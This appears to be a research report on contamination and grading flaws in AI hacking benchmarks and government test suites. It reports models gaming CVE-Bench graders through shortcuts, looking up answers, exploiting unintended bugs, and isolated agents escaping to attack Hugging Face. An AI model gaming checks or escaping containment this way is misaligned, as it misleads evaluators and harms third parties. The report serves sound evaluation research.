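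For the May 2026 version, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model tested. Each model had eight attempts per contract. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and stole $35 million in the simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. Since the attacks came after the cutoff, its training data should not have included accounts of them.

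This result also makes it less likely that the agents in Peng, Wu and Zhou's study failed because the contracts were new to them. Mythos Preview was more capable than the models in that study, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Mythos Preview and Anthropic's earlier models, which stole smaller sums, show that at least some models can exploit contracts whose flaws became public only after the models' training data ended.

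The benchmark has only 12 tasks, so a model that solved all of them could still fail on a fifth of similar contracts. Allowing eight attempts per contract also makes a perfect score easier. A model with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt would exploit all 12 contracts about four times out of five. The score therefore measures what the model can do with repeated attempts more than how reliably it does it.

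The dollar totals depend on even fewer tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's lead largely to its being the only model to exploit every contract. One contract was exploited by no other model, and another by only one other model. A different selection of attacks could have made the lead much smaller, or larger.

Cheng and colleagues published the harness and dataset with their results, so future developers can train on the 12 tasks, deliberately or by accident. This does less harm than publishing secret tasks would, because the attacks were already public and came from an existing collection. Other researchers can also use the harness to add later attacks and run the test. But they need to retest older models on each new version, because stealing $20 million from one set of contracts is not comparable with stealing $20 million from another.

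### Why date splits are getting harder

A date comparison needs enough tasks from after the training cutoff, and fewer tasks qualify as developers train on more recent data. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) counted the qualifying tasks for a benchmark in which models have to recognise vulnerable Java code. The benchmark tests detection rather than exploitation, but the same limit applies to exploitation benchmarks. One of its test sets has 12,139 pieces of code, linked to vulnerabilities published from July 2023 onwards.

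| Model | Training cutoff | Items published after the cutoff | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 10,623 | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 8,259 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 6,840 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 4,945 | 41% |

The benchmark's data end in 2025, so it would have no items newer than a model's 2026 cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff is also a problem for CyberGym, where it was the best model without extended reasoning, because only vulnerabilities from the last few weeks of CyberGym's range were certain to be new to the model.

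Szolnoki and Antal also compared models' scores on the newer items with their scores on all items. They used F1, a measure that rewards finding vulnerable code and penalises false alarms. On a sample of 200 items, six of eight models scored higher on the newer items alone, one scored lower and one scored the same. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older items were harder. As with AICrypto's results, a difference in difficulty could therefore be hiding a benefit from exposure.

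The kernel study had 42 newer vulnerabilities, or about three a month, only because its models' cutoff was almost 14 months before the researchers stopped collecting data. With a cutoff only four months before the end of collection, it would have had about 12. Even with a very large group of older tasks for comparison, 12 newer ones would be enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 40 points or more.

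Smart contracts provide new tasks faster. Peng, Wu and Zhou found 22 suitable attacks in about three weeks, while Cheng and colleagues used 12 from less than five months. The difference probably reflects their sources and selection rules more than the number of attacks that occurred. A benchmark designer could therefore get more tasks by accepting more kinds of incident, but this could also bring in trivial or badly documented cases.

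Testers also may not know the right date. Some developers publish no training cutoff, and a published one may be vague. For three older models, Szolnoki and Antal could give only a range from 2019 to 2022. Traces of a vulnerability can also appear before its official date. A patch is often public before the advisory that explains it, and users may have discussed the crash it causes before anyone realised it was a security problem.

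A stated cutoff may also cover only the first and largest stage of training. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, and this later material can be more recent. In CTF-Dojo, an openly documented case, Zhuo and colleagues further trained existing Qwen3 models on solutions to challenges from as late as 2025. A tester who sorted tasks by the original Qwen3 cutoff could have wrongly counted some of those challenges as unseen.

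Using the release date, as Peng, Wu and Zhou did, avoids most of these problems but delays testing. On the day a model comes out, no vulnerabilities are newer than its release, so the developer can't include such a test in its launch documents. Buyers and governments would have to wait weeks or months for enough tasks, and by then the developer might be about to replace the model.

Comparing models is harder still, because all of them should face the same tasks, and only tasks from after the latest training cutoff among them count as new for every model. Kadam took this approach with programming contests, as Cheng and colleagues did with smart contracts. Whenever testers add a newer model, they may have to discard the existing tasks and run the older models again, if those models are still available.

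## Public exploit benchmarks designed to resist memorised answers

Comparisons by date stop working once a benchmark has too few vulnerabilities newer than the models. Three benchmarks from 2026, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and KEX-bench, use published, patched bugs but change part of the correct answer with every attempt, so a model can't pass by repeating a memorised answer. They also require the agent to turn the bug into some form of control over the target, whereas CyberGym requires only a crash.

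This blocks the simplest kind of memorisation, but a model may still have memorised how other people exploited the same bug. KEX-bench's results suggest that this information could double a strong model's score.

### How the answer changes each time

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome and many other programs. The agent gets the source code from before the fix, the patch and a short description of the bug. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call. The scoring program checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers instead of giving a single pass or fail.

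| Tier | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|
| 5 | Its input runs the faulty code |
| 4 | Its input makes the old version behave differently from the patched one, for example by crashing |
| 3 | It can read or change memory inside V8's sandbox, which walls off the data of a web page |
| 2 | It can locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 | It can redirect the program and run code of its own choosing |

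The patch shows where the fault is, so all nine models tested reached tier 5 on at least 38 bugs. The higher tiers are a better measure of ability. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), for example, counts runs that reach tier 2 or above, because several public models had reached tier 3 but struggled to go further.

The checks for the top three tiers use random values. To test whether an agent can read memory, for instance, the scoring program hides a random number and has the agent's code fetch it. It runs three rounds, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if all three succeed, so a memory address copied from a write-up would fail.

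*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) contains 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. It has two hours to break into the target and read a flag that the harness generates afresh. Because old software usually contains several bugs, another AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended bug.

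*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces KEX-bench, a benchmark of 45 tasks drawn from 40 CVEs in the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task requires a specific effect on a target that changes from run to run. On Windows, the scoring program picks a random value and a random location in memory, and the agent must write that value there. Crashing the machine earns no credit. To test the Linux checks, Jang and colleagues replayed two attacks three times each after a restart had changed the target, and the checks rejected all six attempts. They did not test the Windows checks in this way.

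### Claude Mythos Preview's results

When ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored highest on both. On ExploitBench, it achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs in at least one of six attempts. In three of the six attempts at each bug, the harness sent automatic reminders, for example when the model stopped early. The model succeeded on 18 bugs without reminders and 16 with them, with 13 bugs in both groups.

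None of the eight publicly available models achieved code execution in the same harness. GPT-5.5 did so on one bug in OpenAI's own harness, according to the paper. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported that the total on the public leaderboard was two.

Accounts conflict over who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that they alone conducted all the experiments and that Anthropic only provided credits for its models. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Outsiders can't easily check the Mythos Preview result, because the published transcripts cover only the publicly available models.

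On ExploitGym, the number of flags an agent captured was often much higher than the number of intended bugs it exploited. The last column below shows how many of the intended exploits still worked when Wang, Schiller and colleagues reran those tasks with standard defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Using the intended bug | Intended bug, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
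| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags through other bugs. Wang, Schiller and colleagues read some of the records and found that agents usually noticed a more useful flaw near the one they were studying. But the researchers point out that agents may already know about vulnerabilities in old software. A version from 2024 contains many bugs that people have since found, fixed and written about. The flag total therefore includes bugs the agents discovered and bugs they may have remembered, and the judge excludes both.

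Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 tests here too. Cheng and colleagues say all models received identical prompts, but the ExploitGym paper says Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Two AI judges, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, scored the other models' exploits, and people settled any disagreements. Only the judge built on an Anthropic model scored the runs Anthropic conducted.

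On 58 runs that human experts also judged, the Anthropic judge made two mistakes. It accepted two of the 28 exploits that used the wrong bug, an error rate of about 7% on such exploits. Such errors probably matter little for the ranking. Even if the judge had accepted a quarter of Mythos Preview's wrong-bug exploits, the model's corrected total would be about 134, still ahead of GPT-5.5.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on KEX-bench, solving 14 of 25 Linux tasks and one of 20 Windows tasks when given only the description and the patch. The results don't include Mythos Preview. Jang and colleagues ran the tests, and none of them lists a model developer as an employer.

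### What a model can still use from memory

| What the model remembers | Whether it still helps |
|---|---|
| A flag or target value from an earlier run | No |
| A fixed memory address | Not on ExploitBench, but possibly on ExploitGym |
| Where the bug is | Only a little, because the agent gets the patch or a triggering input |
| A complete exploit that works out addresses as it runs | Yes, once the model has adapted it, although ExploitGym's judge should reject it |
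| A technique that worked on similar bugs | Yes, on all three |

Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions to ExploitBench that contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit. This shows that the check works, but not how often models recite answers, because the agents had leaked or guessed these addresses. The paper's main example is an obvious placeholder. They accept that the models drew on remembered techniques, as human experts do, and claim only that the scoring gives no credit for memorisation, not that they have ruled it out.

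That claim is too strong, because a model that had memorised a good exploit could adapt it to ExploitBench's interface and pass all three rounds. Browsers normally randomise the layout of memory, so a good exploit has to work out the addresses each time it runs. The prompt tells the model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore anything it thinks it knows, but this instruction has the same weakness as the similar one in *CTFusion*.

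ExploitGym is more exposed in one respect, because its default setting turns off address randomisation, so a model could reuse fixed addresses it remembered for that build. The risk is greatest for tasks from KernelCTF, the source of the bugs in *Patch-to-PoC*, because KernelCTF's published exploits target the same kernel builds. Wang, Schiller and colleagues argue that most of their tasks have no widely available solution, which reduces the risk elsewhere. They also instruct the judge to reject copies of public exploits, but the comparison with human experts tested only whether it could recognise the intended bug, so we don't know how well it spots copied exploits.

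KEX-bench best shows how much public material could help, because Jang and colleagues ran every task with and without a reference proof of concept. Across 11 combinations of model and harness, the proof of concept raised the number of successes from 37 to 113 out of 495. Strong models gained far more than weak ones. The five weakest combinations solved nothing without it and at most two tasks with it. Opus 4.6 solved 15 of 45 tasks without it and 31 with it, so at least 16 of its 30 failures became successes.

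This makes r in the first section's formula about 0.5 for Opus 4.6 and close to zero for the weakest models. These estimates are probably too high if the model remembers only a proof of concept, since a memory is usually less complete than a copy, but they may be too low if it remembers a whole exploit. Either way, a random target doesn't make exposure harmless. If r generally rises with ability, exposure will inflate strong models' scores more than weak ones', at least until the strong models have few failures left.

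Jang and colleagues acknowledge that neither version of their test is free of contamination. They couldn't use publication dates to measure it because only three of the 40 CVEs came out after the stated cutoff of any tested model, and only one came out after the cutoffs of the OpenAI models and the two stronger Claude models. Most of the newer tasks were also on Windows, where agents rarely succeeded, so they sensibly did not calculate a success rate for those tasks.

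Memory isn't always enough to solve a task. Of KEX-bench's 20 Windows CVEs, 17 have numbers from 2024 or earlier, yet no model solved more than one of the 20 without the proof of concept. Models can also solve some tasks without relying on memory of the bug. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 bug first reported in October 2025, after the model's training cutoff, so it can't have read a write-up of that bug in training. It started from an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8, and its exploit stopped working with the defences switched on.

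Lee's account of one ExploitBench bug is the most striking evidence that Mythos Preview went beyond published exploits. The bug's public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the approach it used with an earlier exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex. In a comment that Cheng and colleagues published, Lee says the model succeeded "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

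Lee knows the subject well, but nobody can check everything in a model's training data. The bug and other exploits for it were also public, so the model could have reproduced part of the solution from that data and worked out the rest. A page by Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley works, adds that Mythos Preview wrote the first exploit for one CVE on x86-64, the type of processor in most PCs. The page's claims need some caution, because it also says that GPT-5.5 bypassed V8's sandbox about half the time, whereas the paper reports a bypass for two of 41 bugs.

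### How quickly the scores rose

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* welcomed ExploitBench and ExploitGym because they could show a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which older, nearly saturated benchmarks might have hidden. ExploitBench was useful in this way only briefly. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In September, less than four months after the ExploitBench paper came out, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol.

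OpenAI ran these tests itself. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the score combines the capabilities a model shows over five attempts at each bug. It also reports OpenAI's warning that earlier exposure to the bugs may have inflated Astra's result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and recalled a different known one.

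ExploitBench may not detect when a model uses a different bug from the intended one. Its checks for the top three tiers appear to measure only what the attack achieves, and no judge checks which bug the attack used. This weakness will probably get worse, because newer models' training data will cover more of the bugs in the old versions of V8.

OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. Penligent, a security company, reports that the new version contains 20 serious bugs disclosed after Astra's stated cutoff, and that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%.

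If the new bugs were as hard as the old ones and were scored the same way, exposure would have had to turn all of Astra's failures on the old bugs into successes. That is hard to believe, because a proof of concept turned only about half of Opus 4.6's failures on KEX-bench into successes. The new bugs may be harder, or V8's defences may have improved.

The scoring may also differ. With 20 bugs, each is worth five percentage points, so 39.0% can't be the share of bugs that Astra solved. If it is the average success rate per attempt, counting a bug as solved when any of five attempts succeeds would raise the score to about 92%, assuming every bug is equally difficult. Real bugs vary in difficulty, which would lower that figure, but a different scoring rule could still explain much of the drop from 100%.

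The new set is better evidence of the difference between the two models. Sol came out in June, so it is also very unlikely to have trained on these bugs, and Astra scored more than three times as high. Astra's lead therefore doesn't come only from memorising more old exploits.

Models can still improve on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports success rates of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in May. Astra's rate corresponds to about 381 tasks, while the models in the original study solved 239 in total, including some six-hour runs. The test conditions may explain part of the increase. For Sol's results in June, OpenAI used a faster connection than its customers get, which let the model do more work before time ran out.

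Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because some of its bugs may be impossible to exploit and Wang, Schiller and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task. Scores could therefore stop rising well below 100%.

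## Private test sets at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

Random flags and targets can't stop a model from using what it has read about a published bug. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that test new models, therefore also use unpublished tasks. Keeping tasks private has not solved every problem. Models passed some tasks in CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench without using the intended vulnerability, and in 2026 the best models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which AISI has probably never published.

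### How the institutes build and guard private tasks

CAISI added unpublished tasks to CVE-Bench, a public benchmark. This takes less work than building a new benchmark, because the harness and scoring rule already exist, but each task still takes time to build. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) report that setting up one vulnerable application and reproducing the attack took 5 to 24 hours of work.

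Building simulated networks, called cyber ranges, takes specialists. AISI got help from the security company SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking it for its "expertise in designing and building" the ranges. CAISI built another private benchmark, PortBench, itself. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language, so it measures software engineering rather than hacking.

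The institutes also limit what they release. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request, or make them harder for automated programs to collect. It also suggests publishing run records for only a representative part of a benchmark.

AISI generally reports success rates for groups of tasks, which its Frontier AI Trends Report describes as "representative subsets of our full suite". In July 2026 it published results for 70 of its 96 narrow tasks, which each test a specific hacking skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that it chose these 70 to allow comparisons with older models, not to keep the others secret. Leaving tasks out could still change a result without outsiders noticing. AISI checked for this by using all 96 tasks and a budget 20 times larger, and each open model still matched the same closed model.

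### CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench

The public CVE-Bench contains 40 critical vulnerabilities in open-source web applications. All 40 vulnerabilities were published within about six weeks in May and June 2024. In one setting the agent gets the public description of the vulnerability, and in the other it must find the vulnerability itself. Zhu and colleagues call the second setting "zero-day", although the vulnerabilities were already public. The agent passes if it achieves any of eight effects, such as reading secret files, changing the database or making the site unresponsive. In 2025 the best agents passed 13% of the tasks when given the description and five attempts at each.

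CAISI's version combines some of these tasks with private ones. The private tasks also require agents to exploit a known CVE, so the vulnerabilities are public and only the tests are secret. In its prompt, CAISI forbids agents from searching for exploits or detailed analyses, which suggests that such material exists.

When CAISI searched its old test records, it found that models had used shortcuts on several tasks. On one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with data until the server stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server was down, so the attempt passed. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini also passed tasks without exploiting the intended vulnerability, and several models found the same loopholes.

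Hamin and Edelman report that models passed by cheating in at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench runs, about 16 times the rate CAISI found on Cybench. Cheating accounts for a larger share of passes than of runs, because many runs fail. If models pass a little under half the time, as they did on average in a later CAISI comparison, roughly one pass in ten came from cheating.

CAISI published these results for 15 tasks without saying which were private, so the loopholes may have been in the public tasks. But keeping a task secret could not have helped, because the agents did not need to know the answer in advance. They only had to find an easier way to produce the effect that the scoring program checked for.

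Secrecy can make such faults last longer, because fewer people can look for them. After users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could read future fixes in a project's history, they searched the published run records to see how much this had affected the leaderboard. Outsiders can't check a private benchmark this way. CAISI suggests that evaluators who must withhold their records should at least publish the test settings and explain how they checked for cheating.

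CAISI also rewrote its prompt to require that an agent use the described CVE and to count causing the effect any other way as failure. The old prompt lacked this rule, and its ban on looking up "additional" details was so broad that an agent might have avoided downloading the program's source code, a step human researchers often take. CAISI recommends enforcing such rules by having people or another model read the run records, because a rule in a prompt doesn't by itself change the score.

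### What CVE-Bench's developers corrected

*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, reports similar faults in the public version of CVE-Bench. An agent built on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have been too hard for it. It was supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but it was contacting the server directly. The developers changed the server to accept traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

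Another nine tasks required the agent to extract data from a database by making the database pause and timing its response. The scoring program only checked the database's log for a pause instruction, so an agent could pass by including one that the database never carried out. The new version requires actual data from the database, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

Each percentage is larger than the share of the benchmark that the change affected (7.5% for the first and 22.5% for the second), so both almost certainly describe either the affected tasks alone or a relative fall, not a percentage-point drop in the overall score.

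The developers also fixed two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and one that let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. They changed three tasks that shared the same version of one program, so that its weaknesses were no longer all open at once. None of the corrections they list targets the shortcut CAISI had seen, in which agents simply flood a server.

One change in the new version of CVE-Bench does address contamination. The benchmark now generates its secret values when the test starts, instead of storing them in its files, where they could end up in training data. According to Steel.dev, a registry of AI benchmarks, the developers also keep their worked exploits private. Keeping them private offers limited protection, because the developers based many of them on published proofs of concept or patches.

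The corrections help only testers who adopt them. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a 90.0% score for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reported that score in February 2026 using version 1.0 of the benchmark, although CAISI had mentioned the corrected version the previous November. The database fault alone affected 22.5% of the tasks, so the score under the stricter rules could be much lower. It could also be almost the same, since such a strong model may have solved those tasks properly. By that February, the developers had also released version 2.1.0, which no longer accepts a file upload as proof of a successful attack and requires the agent to run code on the server.

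### CAISI's public and private scores side by side

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking reported scores on CVE-Bench and Cybench, which is fully public. The CVE-Bench scores presumably come from CAISI's own version of that benchmark, which is partly private.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
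| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |

The seven models averaged 43% on Cybench and 46% on CVE-Bench. If publication had greatly inflated the Cybench scores, they might be expected to be higher than the CVE-Bench scores. But the two benchmarks test different skills and may differ in difficulty, and CAISI gives each model only one CVE-Bench score, which covers both public and private tasks. Separate scores for the public and private tasks would be a much better test, although with about 15 tasks in total, the margin of error would be very wide.

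The choice of benchmark matters more for comparisons between models. GPT-5 led Opus 4 by 27 points on Cybench but trailed it by one point on CVE-Bench. Cheating may have contributed to this difference, because GPT-5 looked up Cybench answers more often than any other model, and Opus 4 was among the models that bypassed the intended CVE. But CAISI found only three successful lookups by GPT-5, too few to explain the 27-point gap even if GPT-5 had attempted each of the 40 tasks only once.

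By 2026 CAISI had moved CVE-Bench to its list of historical benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores on two hacking tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, both of which are public. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult challenges from Arizona State University's hacking platform, apparently the same archive that supplied CTF-Dojo's training challenges. A developer who trained a model on challenges from that archive could easily have included some of CAISI's test tasks.

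CAISI's clearest contrast between public and private results is in software engineering. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored 74% and 75%, close to Opus 4.6's 79%. On the private PortBench, they scored 44% and 42%, while Opus 4.6 scored 60%. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6, but across CAISI's full set of tests it was closer to GPT-5, a model eight months older.

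Inflated public scores would produce this pattern, but DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive, which is public (the gap is estimated from a sample of the tasks). Harder tests may separate models more clearly, whether or not they are private. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified could also push scores on that benchmark closer together, even if its being public had no effect.

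### AISI's narrow tasks

AISI's narrow suite consists of self-contained hacking tasks in areas such as cryptography, web attacks and the analysis of compiled programs. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks it reported in July 2026, 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten.

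AISI also estimates how long an expert would take on each task. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It uses these times and a model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model should complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

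AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in the suite that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

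Six tasks is a small sample. A model that could solve only 80% of tasks this long would still have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six if they were chosen at random. AISI also had few human timings for the six, so "eight hours" may be wrong for some of them. The longest task was 12 hours, so the results can't show how the models would do on a task that takes a person a week.

A task's length also doesn't always match its difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, even with a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI received a newer version of the model between the two reports, which may account for some of the difference. Before April 2025, no model had completed any expert-level task.

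The suite can still distinguish between weaker models. In July, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. CAISI, using mostly public tests, also judged the two models' hacking ability to be similar. If GLM-5.2 had done well on the public tests mainly because it had trained on them more than Opus 4.6, it should have fallen behind on AISI's tasks. The agreement doesn't rule out that exposure to the public tests helped both models equally.

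### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's simulated networks test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network from the first section, involves about 20 machines, and AISI estimates an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

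| First reported | Model | The Last Ones completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Summer 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The earlier version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial equipment, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack that equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It also completed The Last Ones six times, up from three for the earlier version, but that rise could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter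 of the time.

The most recent results come from a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), updated in August. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the best success rates were 6 and 7 out of 10. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. No model's success rate is close to 100%, so The Last Ones can still distinguish the best models, at least with more than ten attempts each.

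The same assessment compares results on ExploitBench, which is public, and The Last Ones, which is probably private. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 bugs. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11, against 28.5 for the best models. On both tests, the best models did better than Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2. This matching order gives no sign that exposure raised the two Chinese models' ExploitBench scores, but an order with only three positions is weak evidence.

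Both networks are easier than most real targets. They have no defenders or defensive software, agents face no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure there was a route through. AISI plans to add networks with active monitoring and defence because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

### Which of AISI's tasks are private

The near-perfect results on the longest narrow tasks appear to show a benchmark becoming saturated without being published. This assumes the tasks are private, which AISI's reports never state directly.

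The evidence that a test is private is strongest for The Last Ones. The Kimi K3 assessment says its results come from "public and private benchmarks" and calls ExploitBench public. The only other hacking capability test it reports is The Last Ones, which must be the private one if the quoted phrase refers to the published results. Cooling Tower comes from the same programme and is probably private too, but AISI has described its networks in a research paper, so their general design is not secret.

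Less is known about the narrow suite. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by AISI staff and others, names the public releases that its coding, medical and general knowledge tasks came from. For the 71 hacking tasks, it gives only their number, subject areas and test conditions, and says that the results came from earlier AISI tests. This suggests that the public can't download the suite, but it doesn't show that AISI wrote every task from scratch. Some could be adapted from old competitions, in which case a model might have read a write-up of a task that AISI never released.

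Real ability is still the most likely explanation for most of the result. Mythos Preview's results on SCONE-bench show that it can solve some hacking tasks it has not read about. Training on similar tasks could also have contributed, even without a leak.

### How private tasks can leak

Testing a model can expose the tasks. The harness sends the model the instructions and then the output of every command, so whoever hosts the model receives a record of the whole attempt. The record of a successful attempt contains a working solution and usually the flag. A developer could train its next model on these records, deliberately or because they were mixed in with other user data.

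Whether a developer could see a test task depends on where its model runs. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so CAISI tested them on its own rented servers and sent nothing to their developers. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services. The American developers are therefore more likely than the Chinese ones to have seen CAISI's private tasks, and a leak would make the American lead look larger than it is. CAISI calls PortBench "uncontaminated", but for the closed models this depends on the companies not training on what they received.

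Contracts can forbid such training, and neither institute has reported this kind of leak. But repeated tests increase the risk. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones before Anthropic supplied a newer version that did better. Chance or ordinary progress could explain the improvement, but outsiders can't rule out that records of the first test reached the newer version's training data. CAISI acknowledges a similar risk for the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, saying that its "semi-private" tasks may have been exposed to a limited number of third parties.

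Hosting also affects which tests the institutes can run. They tested Kimi K3 on only a selection of hacking tasks because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't explain further. They may have wanted to keep private tasks off servers they didn't control, or the reason may have been purely technical.

The contractors who build the test networks also know the solutions. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made networks to other organisations and builds custom ones to order. An AI developer could buy one and train its models on it. Even if SpecterOps never reused any part of AISI's networks, the same designers might favour the same kinds of weakness, and a model could learn to find them. SpecterOps (2026) also says that it built its environments to challenge experienced security professionals. If training courses have used any of the same material, their participants will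 have seen the solutions.

The institutes reveal some information about the tests when they publish examples. CAISI illustrated its findings with an extract from a CVE-Bench run that shows both the intended attack and the shortcut. A future model trained on the page could use either. AISI's charts name the main milestones in The Last Ones, which roughly outlines the route. These details help readers judge the results, and an outline is far less useful to a model than a full solution. But a tester can't withdraw the details once they are in training data.

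Finally, an agent with internet access can carry private material out of the test as well as bring answers in. For example, if it pastes part of a program into a search engine, it gives that code to another company. Blocking internet access is an obvious protection, but it can fail. In the July 2026 incident from the first section, METR, a research non-profit, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face. An agent that escapes like this could copy the private tasks to a place where other models' developers would later collect them.

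## Undiscovered vulnerabilities as a test

An undiscovered bug has no known answer that could leak, unlike a private task, whose writers know the answer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave this as a reason for testing Claude Mythos Preview on zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model had mostly saturated Anthropic's benchmarks, and that it was hard to tell new ability from remembered solutions using scores on known vulnerabilities. When they asked the model to exploit some old Linux bugs, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. They argue that a model's discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine" because it can't remember a bug that nobody knew about.

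Asking models to find undiscovered vulnerabilities works well against the problem of memorised solutions, but it is a poor basis for comparing models because nobody knows how many bugs there were to find.

### How Anthropic looked for bugs

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container without internet access, which also kept Mythos Preview from looking up solutions. They then asked the model, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a fault might be and ran the program to check. Finally, it reported either no bug or a bug with a proof of concept.

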